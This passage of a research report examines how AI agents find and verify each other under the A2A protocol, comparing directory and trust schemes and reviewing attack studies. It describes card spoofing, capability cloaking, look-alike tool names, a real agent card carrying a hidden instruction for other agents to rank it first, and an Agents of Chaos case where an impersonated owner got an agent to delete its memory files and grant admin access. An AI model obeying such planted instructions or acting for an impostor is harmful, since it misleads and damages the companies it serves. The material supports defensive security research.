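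The more serious limitation for Alder is that the card in this exchange describes Alder, while Alder wants to know who is asking it to move a delivery. Birch's agent may not have a card, since an agent that only sends work to others does not need one. If it does have one, anyone can download it, so pointing to Birch's card does not prove that a caller is Birch.

A2A's standard message format doesn't have a field for the sender's signature either. Two of the four lookups in the original example, Birch's card and the key that signs its messages, are therefore extra checks that the companies would have to arrange themselves. They could agree on a protocol extension that adds signatures to messages, or agree that Birch will use the same key for its card and its mutual TLS certificate, which would tie the caller to the card. Without such an arrangement, Alder has only the credential in the HTTP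 header to identify the caller.

Suppose both companies sign their cards and check each other's signatures, but Birch logs in with an API key. A thief who copies the API key can send requests to Alder as Birch. The cards are still genuine and their signatures valid, so checking them doesn't help Alder notice the theft. Mutual TLS would make this harder, because the thief would need Birch's private key, which Birch never sends to anyone. Alder would still need its own record of which certificate belongs to Birch, and someone at Alder would have to confirm that with Birch before the first delivery.

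## Where do agents look each other up, and who vouches for the entry?

Alder and Birch already trade, so someone at Alder can phone Birch and ask which certificate belongs to Birch's agent. A company needs another way to get that information if its agent deals with hundreds of others, or with one it has just encountered.

The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes three ways a client can find a server's card: a fixed address on the server's own domain, a curated registry, and direct configuration. Birch's agent would use one of these to find Alder's card, and Alder can use the same methods to find Birch's card and key. If Birch gets a wrong entry, its agent sends orders, and perhaps a password, to a stranger, whereas a wrong entry on Alder's side leads its agent to accept a stranger's requests as Birch's.

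### Three routes to a card

An agent that knows a company's web domain can fetch the card from the fixed path `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. It has to trust whoever controls the domain and the certificate authorities that vouch for the connection. Nobody reviews the card before it is published. The most likely mistake is to start from the wrong domain, such as the look-alike of Birch's domain in the earlier example.

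In a curated registry, an operator collects cards from many companies, and agents search them by skill or provider. The searcher trusts the operator to check who is registering and to correct wrong entries. A false entry for Birch would mislead every company that searched for it. A2A doesn't define how an agent registers or how others search, so a company with many agents has to build or buy an index, as Ghumare points out. Registries don't have to be public. Google Cloud's *Call an agent using its registry A2A endpoint* requires viewer permission even to look up an agent.

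With direct configuration, Alder's staff put Birch's address or its whole card into a settings file. They have to trust their own work and whoever gave them the details. A wrong entry affects only Alder, but it stays in use until someone notices. A correct entry can stop working when Birch moves its agent, because Alder's file doesn't update automatically.

### The main directory proposals

In *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (2026), Jimenez, Feng and three other engineers at the telecoms company Ericsson compared fifteen ways of finding agents. They found none that suited every situation, from using tools bundled with an application to searching the open internet. For Alder, the proposals differ mainly in who can create an entry and what they have to prove first.

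Several proposals use the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns domain names into network addresses. In *Agent Identity and Discovery* (Nemethi, 2026), or AID, a company publishes a short text record under the label `_agent` on its domain. The record gives the agent's address, the protocol to use, a hint about how to log in and, optionally, a public key. A client must look up exactly the host name it received, without trying the parent domain, and must give up if it finds two valid records. If the record includes a key, the agent at that address must sign a message to prove it holds the matching private key.

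A rival proposal, DNS-AID, puts more detail into DNS and can use DNSSEC, which signs DNS records so that clients can detect tampering. In both designs, anyone who controls a domain's DNS settings can create an entry.

The Agent Name Service (ANS) puts a registration authority between the company and the directory. Agent Community, which maintains the competing AID, describes the second version of ANS in *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* (2026). The authority checks whether an applicant controls a domain, using the same automated method that many websites use to get their certificates. It then issues certificates for the server and the agent's identity and enters the registration in a transparency log, a public record that the operator can only add to. The log can't prevent a false registration, but Birch could find one in its name if it monitored the log. GoDaddy, which sells domain names,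 has built a public registration authority of this kind.

AGNTCY, an open-source project, has a directory that many organisations can host together. Each agent's record lists skills from a shared catalogue of more than a hundred. The servers jointly hold an index of these skills, with no central copy. A client searches by skill, learns which servers hold matching records and fetches those records. Each record's identifier depends on its contents, so a client can detect changes but can't tell from the identifier who wrote the record. Jimenez and colleagues call this the most complete federated directory they found, though they list no trust mechanism for it. The directory also doesn't index A2A cards directly, so Birch would have to publish a second description.

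The NANDA index comes from a project led by Ramesh Raskar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It keeps a small signed record for each agent, which points to a longer description stored elsewhere, so an agent can change its description without changing the index. Outside organisations can sign particular facts in that description, such as a safety certification. At a standards meeting in July 2026, Raskar argued that without DNS as the anchor, different parties may maintain an agent's identity, its description and the software that runs it. Any directory then has to connect the three.

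Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) has the most commercial support. Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec* reports that eleven companies published the draft on 17 June 2026. A company lists its agents and tools in an AI Catalog, a file named `ai-catalog.json` at a fixed path on its domain. Each entry has an identifier, a name, a type and either the description itself or a link to it, so an entry can point to an A2A card. Registries collect these catalogs and make them searchable, as search engines do with web pages. Help Net Security's *Google’s open standard for AI agents to discover and verify tools* explains that identity in ARD is based on domain ownership.

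A catalog can include a signed statement of who published it, but specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* finds two weaknesses. As with agent cards, an intruder can replace the key if the company keeps it on the same website as the catalog. The signature also covers only the statement about the publisher, not the entries, so the intruder could change an entry's link to point to a different agent without invalidating the signature. Specification.website removed its own signature for these reasons and recommends signing only if the key is somewhere the intruder could not reach, such as a DNS record protected by DNSSEC.

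| Proposal | Who runs it | What an applicant must prove | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS records (AID, DNS-AID) | Each domain's owner | Control of the domain's DNS settings | Individual drafts; Agent Community considers its own AID specification final |
| Agent Name Service | A registration authority, such as GoDaddy's | Control of the domain, through an automated test | Draft with a public implementation (April) |
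| AGNTCY directory | Participating organisations; Cisco runs a production server | No trust check in the Ericsson comparison | Draft with open-source software (July) |
| NANDA index | A research project at MIT | Possession of a signing key; outsiders may vouch for facts | Research design, absent from the Ericsson comparison (July) |
| ARD and AI Catalog | Each domain's owner, plus registries that collect the catalogs | Control of the domain | Draft (November) |

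Most of these checks establish control of a domain, which helps Alder only if it knows that the domain belongs to Birch.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has begun work on a common method for looking up agents. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so an individual draft has no official standing, but in October 2026 the IETF approved the charter of a working group, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026). The group will standardise how a client obtains basic public information about an agent, such as its address and protocol, on local networks, within single organisations, and between parties that already have a trust relationship. The charter excludes searches across the wider internet, identity management and ways of evaluating trust.

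Experts had disagreed about these limits in July, according to IETF (2026) minutes. Jonathan Rosenberg called discovery across the whole internet "unsolvable", and Eric Rescorla called it "not plausible". Usama Sardar objected to leaving out trust, because an agent searching at that scale could find malicious peers. The narrower plan is more likely to produce a standard, but companies will still have to decide whom to trust.

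### Four ways to vouch for a stranger

The simplest arrangement is a single root authority that every company trusts. Each company installs the authority's public key once and can then verify any other member. Adding a company takes one registration, but anyone who steals the authority's private key can impersonate any member.

Companies can instead exchange keys as equals. Alder accepts certificates that Birch issues to its own agents because the two firms have swapped public keys, and neither needs an outsider's approval. A mistake in one exchange affects only that pair. However, *n* companies that all deal with each other need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 exchanges, so ten companies need 45 and a hundred need 4,950. Directories that connect as equals face a further problem, because Jimenez and colleagues found no standard that lets different designs exchange registrations.

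OpenID Federation avoids most of these exchanges with chains of signed statements. An organisation at the top, called a trust anchor, signs statements about the organisations below it, which can sign statements about their own members. Alder needs only the anchor's key. The method was designed for login systems, and Agent Community lists it among the older standards that agent designs build on.

A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that resolves to a document containing its owner's public keys. The owner can create one without asking a central authority. Some DIDs store the document on a blockchain, but a `did:web` DID keeps it on the owner's website, so Alder would again depend on Birch's domain. A DID can show that Alder is dealing with the same key holder as last month. To learn that this key holder is Birch, Alder still needs a statement from someone it trusts.

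### Alder checks Birch in two ways

Suppose first that Alder and Birch use a registry as their single authority. *SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026) proposes a signed card for this arrangement. It is an individual draft with no official standing and an expiry date of 1 September 2026.

1. Birch's agent registers and gives the registry its public key. The registry confirms that it is dealing with Birch, then signs a card containing the key and an expiry date.
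2. Birch's agent sends this card to Alder with its request. It can hide skills that are irrelevant to Alder, because the card holds only a fingerprint of each optional section until the agent reveals it.
3. Alder checks that the card names a registry it trusts, then verifies the registry's signature and the expiry date. It also checks that the revealed sections match their fingerprints.
4. Birch's agent signs a further statement with its private key, which shows that it is the agent on the card and not someone who copied it.

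The last step fills a gap in ordinary A2A, where anyone can download Birch's card and present it. But the check depends on step 1. If the registry's staff believe an impostor, the remaining steps will confirm the impostor as Birch. The sample card in the draft is valid for about a year, so the registry would need a way to withdraw it before it expires.

Now suppose Birch belongs to a suppliers' association, which belongs to an industry body that Alder trusts. All three use OpenID Federation, and Alder's staff have installed the industry body's public key.

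1. Alder fetches a statement from Birch's domain, signed with Birch's main key. It includes the key that Birch's agent uses to log in, and names the association as the organisation above Birch.
2. Alder asks the association for its own signed statement about Birch, which includes Birch's main public key.
3. Alder asks the industry body for a signed statement about the association, which includes the association's public key.
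4. Alder checks the chain from the top. The industry body's key verifies the statement about the association, the association's key verifies the statement about Birch, and Birch's main key verifies Birch's own statement. None of them may have expired.
5. Birch's agent proves that it holds the private key for logging in.

If an intruder takes over Birch's website and publishes new keys, the association's statement still contains the old key, so step 4 fails. A card that relies on a key from the same website would pass. The industry body doesn't need to know Birch, which makes it easier to add members. But Alder now depends on the association's judgement as well as the industry body's, and an association that admits members carelessly could vouch for an impostor.

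### How many companies publish cards?

Few companies seem to use public discovery so far. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, reports a July survey of 22,341 web hosts belonging to companies that offer APIs. Of these, 20,185 answered, and 65 providers served a card. That is about 0.3% of the hosts that answered, even though API companies ought to adopt such a standard early. The scan of 36.1 million domains mentioned earlier also found few cards. Both counts miss agents that companies find through private registries or direct configuration.

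Lane found that only 10 of the 65 cards passed every check. Another 14 had minor faults, and 41 broke what Lane considered a firm requirement of A2A 1.0. However, some of the checks reflect the older version 0.3. Lane faulted cards for lacking a top-level `url` field and for using `supportedInterfaces`, which replaced it in version 1.0. Lane also counted 40 cards that declared no protocol version, which version 1.0 places inside each interface entry. Some of the 41 cards may therefore be valid, and some of the 10 that passed may be invalid.

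Other faults don't depend on this confusion. Twelve cards gave their skills in the wrong format, and some did the same with their capabilities. Fifteen were available only at a path that A2A abandoned in July 2025, where a current client would not look. So at least 15 of the 65 cards (23%) had a serious problem, but the survey doesn't show that most did. Lane blames the lack of any tool in the publishing process to tell these companies about their mistakes.

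Some cards also had little to do with A2A. Even among the ten that passed, several described or pointed to MCP tool servers. Lane concludes that companies want a standard way to advertise what their software can do, whether or not it exchanges tasks with other agents. The number of cards is therefore a poor measure of how many agents accept work from peers.

Lane also considers a card impossible to fake, because it has to come from the provider's own host. This is true of Birch's real domain unless someone breaks into it, but an impostor can publish a card on its own domain.

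### Should one registry vouch for everyone?

A central registry can vet agents before listing them and remove bad ones quickly. If someone steals Birch's key, the operator can delete or correct one entry, and every later search will reflect the change, but clients that have already looked Birch up won't see it unless they search again. Jimenez and colleagues note that companies that publish cards on their own domains have no standard way to notify clients that have already read them.

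In a mailing-list discussion that Karp (2025) quotes, the engineer Gaowei Chang says central registries make agents easier to find and their names more consistent, but expects them to need ongoing maintenance and to raise barriers for newcomers.

The value of the vetting depends on what the operator checks. The official registry for MCP servers confirms that a publisher controls the name it registers, through a GitHub account, a DNS record or a web page. The A2A Registry, a public website, regularly tests whether the agents it lists are still available. Neither check would show that an agent is honest or that its company sends only legitimate requests. A registry that investigated those things would be more useful to Alder, but also slower and more expensive to join.

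A central registry is also a single point of failure. Alder could not verify new partners during an outage, and an intruder could give every member a false key at once. The operator might also favour its own agents or charge heavily for inclusion. *The discovery problem no one has solved*, an essay by the software vendor TinyFish, compares this risk with the two dominant app stores and their 30% commissions. The comparison is imperfect because a company can always configure a known partner directly, while most phone users depend on their app store. It fits better when agents are looking for new partners, since they may never learn about a company that the registry leaves out.

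ARD reduces this risk by letting companies publish their own catalogs, which any registry can collect. Google's *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* promotes the design as decentralised and open, but also offers Google's own registry as a product. Open catalogs would make it easier to start a competing registry, but one might still dominate, just as a few search engines handle most searches even though anyone can collect web pages.

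Alder can depend less on any registry by using it only to find agents and relying on someone else to vouch for them. For example, it could search Google's registry for a carrier but accept only keys that its industry body has confirmed. A dishonest registry could then hide good carriers from Alder, but could not pass off an impostor as one of them. Alder already knows Birch, so a key for Birch that someone has confirmed by phone and entered directly is probably safer than any public listing.

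## How are agent identities faked, and how often does it work?

A key that someone at Alder has confirmed by phone is hard to fake, but agents often know each other only by a name on a card or beside a message. An impostor can copy Birch's name, attach another address to it, claim skills its agent doesn't have, or write to Alder from an account that looks like Birch's. Researchers have tried all four in laboratories, and the attacks mostly succeeded when the targeted agent had only text to judge by. Very few public reports describe similar attacks in real use.

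### A copied name

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a set of security tests for A2A, includes the most direct test of copied names. The researchers built a system from the A2A project's published sample programs, in which a host agent shares a user's request among three remote agents. All four agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system acted in turn as a travel, healthcare and finance service, with different instructions, tools and cards for each. Two of the six attacks concern identity.

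| Attack | What the attacker does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Card spoofing | Publishes near-copies of a genuine agent card | About 82% |
| Capability cloaking | Runs an agent that can do things its card doesn't mention | 100% |
| Cycle overflow | Gets agents to pass work around without ever finishing it | 100% |
| Half-open task flooding | Opens many tasks that need further input and never supplies it | 100% |
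| Agent-side request forgery | Gets an agent to fetch private data from its own network | 100% |
| Artifact-triggered script injection | Hides a program in a result, to run in the user's browser | 100% |

In each card-spoofing trial, an agent saw one genuine card and ten altered copies, and had to identify the genuine one. Averaged over several models, agents failed in 82.0% of travel trials, 81.6% of healthcare trials and 82.8% of finance trials. Grok 4 did best but also made mistakes. An agent choosing at random would fail about 91% of the time, so the models did only slightly better than guessing.

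The 82% comes from an unusually hard test, with ten copies for each genuine card, and from models dating from 2025 or earlier, so it is not the chance that a fake Birch would deceive Alder. A better model might not help much, though, because a careful copy may differ from the original only in its address. To know which address is right, the agent needs a source other than the cards, such as a stored key or an allowlist entry.

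A false label can also change whose advice an agent seeks. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested systems in which one agent, the orchestrator, assigned work to four others, one of which had a harmful goal. The orchestrator saw a label for each agent showing whether it belonged to the orchestrator's own model family. The orchestrator obtained the harmful agent's answer in 25.9% of tasks when the labels were true and in 74.6% when they were reversed.

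Reversing the labels had a much smaller effect on the system's final action. The harmful answer determined that action in 25.3% of tasks with reversed labels, compared with 18.1% with true ones. Some of this difference may not come from the labels, because the mix of models also changes with the label in the paper's examples.

Proof that the labels were true did not make these systems safer. In a further test with one orchestrator model, Minimax-M3, attested labels raised a score for final harm from 17.6 to 24.1 in one software framework, and by less in two others. Mao and colleagues think the proof made the harmful agent more credible. Hiding the labels improved most of the study's measures, but final harm still rose slightly in two of the three frameworks. All these agents worked inside a single system, so the results may not carry over to agents run by separate companies. Still, Alder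 could easily hide Birch's name from the language model that judges the request. Alder's ordinary code needs the name to check the allowlist, but the model may not need it.

### The right name at the wrong address

An agent can request a tool by the correct name and still reach the wrong server. In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happened with MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools. In their test, a bank's assistant had to authorize a payment through an approved provider, but an attacker's server offered a tool with the same name as the provider's. MCP has no standard way to tie a tool's name to its provider, so the assistant's software had to choose between the two servers.

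A scripted selector, rather than a language model, made the choice 100 times under each condition.

| Selection rule | Condition | Wrong provider's tool ran |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first match | Approved provider listed first | 0 of 100 |
| Take the first match | Attacker listed first | 100 of 100 |
| Take the best description | Approved provider's description has more signs of trust | 0 of 100 |
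| Take the best description | Attacker's description has more signs of trust | 100 of 100 |
| Take the best description, and break ties at random | Identical descriptions | 52 of 100 |

The first-match rule gave the same results whether the servers came from a settings file or a registry. These numbers don't estimate how often the mistake happens in practice, because a rule that always takes the first entry can only give 0 or 100, and random choice between two tools gives about 50. The study shows that none of the rules checked who ran the server, so the right provider got the payment only when the order or the descriptions happened to favour it.

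Anbiaee and colleagues warn that the experiment doesn't transfer directly to A2A, which connects agents to other agents rather than to tools. But they also point out that A2A doesn't ensure that agent names are unique. If Birch's agent searched a registry for "Alder deliveries" and took the first result, it would be using the same rule as the selector.

An attacker can also change the address on a genuine card. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues consider a bad card more harmful on a real company's hijacked domain than on a new domain, because the attacker benefits from any earlier vetting of the company, including its place on allowlists. They also cite a laboratory test by Deshmukh and colleagues in which altered cards sent orchestrators to an attacker's address.

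If Birch's agent has no stored key for checking the card's signature, it could compare the address with the one it used last time and ask a person about any change. This would cause some delay whenever Alder really moved its agent, but companies probably don't do that often.

### False claims about skills

An agent can have a genuine name and address but a false description. In the capability cloaking test, Li and colleagues placed one agent with hidden abilities among honest ones and gave the system ordinary tasks. They counted the attack as successful if the system did not detect the mismatch. The 100% success rate is less surprising than it sounds, because A2A is designed to hide an agent's tools and plans from its peers, and apparently nothing in the sample system compared what an agent did with what its card described.

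The hidden abilities lowered the system's score on ordinary tasks from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance. A client that measured the quality of its results might therefore notice that something was wrong, but it wouldn't be able to tell which agent had caused it. Li and colleagues tested a filter from NVIDIA as a defence, but only against the four attacks that don't concern identity.

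A card can also contain exaggerated claims. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe ten ways to manipulate a card, in three groups. The first group influences which agent a client selects, through hidden instructions or inflated claims about accuracy. The second misrepresents skills, for example by listing several that look harmless separately but are dangerous in combination. The third helps a bad card pass inspection, for instance with look-alike letters or a large amount of irrelevant text.

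To see how common such cards are, the same researchers examined the 310 valid cards from their scan of 36.1 million domains. Two reviewers labelled every card independently. They agreed on 300 and disagreed only about whether the other ten were benign or suspicious. After discussion, the reviewers classified 282 cards as benign, 27 as suspicious and 1 (0.3%) as malicious, so about 9% of the cards gave some cause for concern.

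The paper's main example of manipulation in a real card is quite mild. The description of a cryptocurrency analysis agent was full of ordinary advertising, but it also included a one-sentence instruction for other agents to make this agent their top recommendation. A language model choosing between suppliers might obey that instruction, which a person might skip over as marketing.

The reviewers judged only the text of each card and did not test whether any agent behaved as its card described. If an impostor had copied Birch's card word for word onto a look-alike domain, the reviewers would probably have labelled the copy benign. The scan therefore gives a rough idea of how many public cards contain suspicious text, but not of how many belong to impostors.

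### Can software spot a bad card?

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built SecCard, which checks a card before an agent acts on it. It first discards any card missing any of A2A's eight required fields. Ordinary code then looks for warning signs such as disguised letters, addresses inside private networks, unsupported performance claims and skills that don't fit the agent's stated purpose. Each sign adds points. A card with three to seven points counts as suspicious, and one with eight or more counts as malicious.

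A language model then judges what the text means. This judge has no tools and no memory of other cards, so a hidden instruction might corrupt its verdict but couldn't make it do anything else. The software also marks the card's text as untrusted before the judge reads it. SecCard returns the verdicts from the code and the judge, and the operator decides how to combine them and what to do with a suspicious card.

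The published results cover only the model judge, not the whole checker. The researchers tested nine models on three sets of cards. The first set was the 310 real cards, in which the judge had to flag the 28 that reviewers had labelled suspicious or malicious. For the second, the researchers inserted each of the ten manipulations into each of 60 benign real cards, which gave 600 attacks and 60 untouched originals. The third was 260 synthetic cards written by another language model, all containing attacks. In the second and third sets, a malicious card counted as caught only if the judge called it malicious, not just suspicious.

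| Judge | Bad real cards caught | Benign real cards flagged | Inserted attacks caught | Synthetic attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 17.0% | 86.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 28.4% | 92.3% | 86.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100.0% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
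| Llama 3.1 | 96.4% | 44.0% | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| Phi-4 | 100.0% | 46.5% | 56.8% | 42.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 25.8% |

The GPT-5.5 judge did best on the inserted attacks, catching 97.0% of them while wrongly flagging 1 of 60 benign cards (1.7%). On the larger set of real cards, it wrongly flagged 14 of the 282 benign ones (5.0%).

The gap was much bigger for other judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 15% of the 60 untouched originals but 45.7% of all the benign real cards, and Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 5% and 25.9%. The 60 were supposed to be a random sample of those cards, but chance is very unlikely to produce differences this large. The paper doesn't explain them, and until someone does, the false-alarm rates from the full set are safer to use.

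A model that does well on one kind of attack may do badly on another. On the synthetic cards, GPT-5.5 caught every hidden instruction but only 67% of the cards with missing or contradictory details. The weaker judges had particular trouble with boasts meant to win a higher ranking. Phi-4 and Mistral Nemo each caught 17% of them. GPT-5.5 caught 89% of attempts to get a favourable verdict by asking the judge for one, and Mistral Nemo caught 23%.

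These tests measured whether a judge recognised an attack, not whether the attack would have deceived an agent. The researchers also wrote the attacks to fit their own ten categories. An attacker could test several versions of a card against a popular judge and publish one that passed, so the detection rate in practice might be lower.

### False alarms when nobody is checking

Three of the nine judges wrongly flagged more than 40% of the benign real cards. Two of these three also caught all 28 bad cards, so they would look excellent if measured only by detection rate.

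Suppose Alder's agent reads 1,000 cards while looking for carriers, and ten of them are bad. If GPT-5.5 judged them at its rates for real cards, it would catch about nine of the bad cards and flag about 49 harmless ones. Someone at Alder could review those 58 cards in a morning. Claude Haiku 4.5 would catch all ten but also flag about 450 harmless cards, and the person reviewing them would soon stop reading carefully.

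Without a reviewer, the agent must either accept or reject every card the judge marks "suspicious". If it rejects them all, Alder loses honest carriers and may never find out, because the job goes to somebody else. The rejected carriers won't know either, since the check happens before any contact. If the agent accepts suspicious cards, it lets in many of the attacks that the judge flagged.

A more lenient judge doesn't solve the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrongly flagged only 2 of the 282 benign cards, but it missed 5 of the 28 bad ones and almost a third of the inserted attacks. The best choice depends on the job. An agent collecting price estimates could accept suspicious cards and discard odd answers later. An agent about to hand over goods should probably reject those cards, or use only carriers that someone at Alder has approved.

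### The wrong account behind a message

An impostor can also skip the card and write to an agent directly. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several AI agents email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and control of their own virtual computers. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks using the agents and trying to make them fail.

One researcher changed their Discord display name to the name of an agent's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, the agent noticed that the account's permanent user number didn't match the owner's and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. There, the agent had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the researcher as its owner. It deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, changed its own name and gave the researcher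 administrative access.

Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's permanent user number in the agent's instructions so that the agent can check it in every channel. They say this is harder when agents work across several platforms, which may not share such a number. They report only one case, in which one person impersonated another, so it provides no success rate. But the same weakness could affect requests between companies. If Alder's agent recognises a false Birch in one task and doesn't record this outside that task, the impostor can start another.

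Sometimes the server is at fault rather than the model. In *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) attacked the official server for CORAL, a protocol that combines messages between agents with blockchain payments. In all 50 attempts, the server let a client join a session under an invented agent identifier that was not on the session's list of members. In another 50, it accepted a wrong secret key every time, as long as the client had the right session number.

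The missing check therefore allowed an intruder to read the messages in a session but not tamper with them, because the server rejected every altered or repeated message. Software like this usually responds the same way to the same request, so the 50 successes probably reflect one programming error rather than a general success rate. The developers could correct the error without changing the protocol.

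Louck and colleagues assessed the other two protocols less directly. They built a simulation of ACP and deliberately left some signature checks incomplete, because they considered this a common mistake. Impersonation succeeded in several trials. The researchers did not attack A2A but rated it from earlier publications. It came out worst, with 12 of 14 possible weaknesses. CORAL had five confirmed weaknesses and four partial ones, and ACP had six confirmed and six partial.

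This ranking is weak evidence that A2A is the least safe of the three. CORAL got credit for attacks that its server blocked, and A2A had no opportunity to block any. The ratings also predate version 1.0 of A2A. Anbiaee and colleagues compared A2A with a different set of protocols and also rated it from documents. They generally considered it a moderate risk because access tokens limit what an impostor can do.

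### Incidents in real use

All the success rates so far come from experiments. The manipulative cryptocurrency card was real, but there is no report that it deceived anyone. Two events from early 2026 come closer to identity fraud between agents, though neither is a clear example.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, launched in late January, according to *Agents run amok* (Kirk, 2026), written for the identity company Okta. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* reports that the site exposed credentials, private messages and almost 35,000 owners' email addresses. Anyone who found an agent's credentials could have posted as that agent. The exposed data also suggested that about 1.5 million agent accounts belonged to 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 each. Other users had little means of telling whether an account was a genuine agent, a hijacked one,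 a script or a person. A company that judged agents by their popularity on such a site might count the same person's opinion many times.

The other event was a theft in which malicious software copied an AI assistant's files from an infected computer on 13 February 2026. Rekt News' *Identity Theft 2.0* describes the case, which the security firm Hudson Rock documented. The files included a token for remote access and the keys the assistant used to sign messages. It is unclear whether anyone used them. A thief who used the keys would not need to fake a name or a card, because the signatures would be valid.

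No public report seems to describe a company's agent accepting work from an impostor posing as another company's agent. This may be because few companies let their agents take requests from outsiders. But companies rarely have a reason to publicise such mistakes, and some may not have noticed them. If a thief had used Birch's stolen credentials to move a delivery last month, Alder's records would show an ordinary request from Birch, and nobody would discover the fraud until they looked for the parts.

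## What can change between a check and the action it allows?

A genuine request from Birch can still go wrong if something changes after Alder's agent has made its checks. In the first Alder and Birch example, the certificate authority revoked Birch's certificate while the agent was waiting for the carrier. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race.

### An old fault in operating systems

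*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) describes a fault that occurs when a program checks some property of an object and then acts as if the property still holds when it no longer does. Two research projects described this fault in the 1970s.

One example is a Unix program that delivered mail. The program had full control of the computer, so before adding a message to a user's mailbox, it checked that the mailbox was an ordinary file. Just after this check, an attacker could replace the mailbox with a link to the system's password file. The program would then write to the password file, which could give the attacker control of the computer.

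This kind of race can happen only if a program leaves an interval between two events, the second of which depends on the first, and someone can use that interval to change what the first event established. The mail program would have been safe on a computer where only trusted users could replace a mailbox. A defender can therefore close the interval or prevent the change.

Whether a checked file can be swapped for another before the action depends on how the program refers to it. If a Unix program uses the file's path name, the system looks up the path each time, so another program can change which file it leads to between the check and the action. The program can avoid this by using a file descriptor, a number that stays attached to one file once the program has opened it, although someone may still be able to edit the file's contents.

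Bishop and Dilger also built a tool that searched a program's source code for risky pairs of file operations. In one version of the mail program sendmail, it reported 24 possible intervals for a person to examine. They showed that no tool can solve the general problem completely. Finding such intervals in an agent is probably harder, because a language model chooses the sequence of steps while the agent runs.

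### What can change while an agent works

An ordinary program can act within milliseconds of a check. An agent usually takes longer because its language model has to process the result and choose the next step. The check and the action are separate tool calls, and other software can change the data between them. Some tasks take hours, for example when an A2A server pauses for information or another credential.

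Alder's agent also refers to most things by name. "Birch's card" means whatever is at Birch's address when the agent looks, and "order 4471" means whatever the order system holds under that number. Several things could change while the agent arranges the delivery.

| What Alder's agent checked | What may happen before it acts | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Birch's status | Birch reports a stolen key, or Alder ends the contract | Alder acts for a thief or a former partner |
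| Birch's card | Birch moves its agent to a new address | Alder sends confirmation to the old address |
| The order | Birch cuts it from 400 brackets to 40 | Alder reserves far too much space |
| Space at the other warehouse | Another delivery fills it | The lorry arrives at a full warehouse |
| A manager's approval | Another copy of the agent uses it | Alder carries out one approval twice |

Most of these changes are ordinary business events. A dishonest peer could also cause some of them deliberately, for instance by changing an order's destination after a manager has approved it. The software behind Birch's agent can change too, and Alder could miss this if it checks the software's attestation only at the start.

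### How many tasks leave room for a race?

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduces TOCTOU-Bench, a test for studying these races in agents. Lilienthal and Hong began with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a simulated environment for banking, chat, travel and office work. They removed tasks meant to test hidden instructions and tasks that needed only one tool call, which left 66.

The researchers then examined the reference solution to each task by hand. They counted a task as vulnerable if an early step read something, such as an inbox or calendar, and a later step relied on it being unchanged. By this standard, 56 of the 66 tasks (85%) were vulnerable. The standard is broad, since it would cover an agent that finds a free hour in a calendar and then books a meeting. The paper doesn't describe anyone changing the data during a run, so the 85% is only the share of tasks that could go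 wrong.

The researchers tested three defences, using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the main language model. The first rewrote the user's request to discourage plans that check something early and rely on the result later. The number of vulnerable plans fell only from 55 to 53, though no safe task became vulnerable. They think the requests were too explicit to leave the agent much choice of tools.

The second defence was meant to detect risky sequences automatically. GPT-4o read the description of every tool and labelled each ordered pair as risky or safe. A monitor then checked the agent's plan and was meant to stop the agent before it completed a risky pair. The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences among the reference solutions and 14% of those the agent planned itself. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, it scored 0.62 and 0.57 respectively. Lilienthal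 and Hong attribute these results to a lack of context, because the monitor had only the tools' descriptions, while the human reviewers also considered the user's request and the plan.

The third defence combined a risky pair of tools into one that performs both steps without returning to the model in between. In the chat tasks, this cut the average gap between the check and the action from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. All three defences together cut it from 1.77 seconds to 0.08, a reduction of 95%. Combining tools works best where a fixed rule can decide whether to go ahead, because the model can't consider the result of the check before the action.

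With all three defences, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The paper doesn't explain how the 12% relates to the 55 vulnerable plans, which make up 83% of the 66 tasks. If the 12% and 8% are shares of all 66 tasks, the number of vulnerable runs fell from about eight to about five.

One possible explanation is that the 12% includes only the runs that the automatic monitor flagged. The monitor caught 14% of the vulnerable sequences in the agent's own plans, and 14% of 55 is also about eight. If so, the fall to 8% doesn't measure any change in the many races that the monitor missed. In any case, a difference of about three runs is weak evidence that the defences made execution safer, and the shorter gap is the study's clearest result.

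### Web pages that change while the agent thinks

In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents on web pages that could change after the agent had looked at them but before it acted. They gave the agents 14 tasks, nine on pages built for the study and five on real websites.

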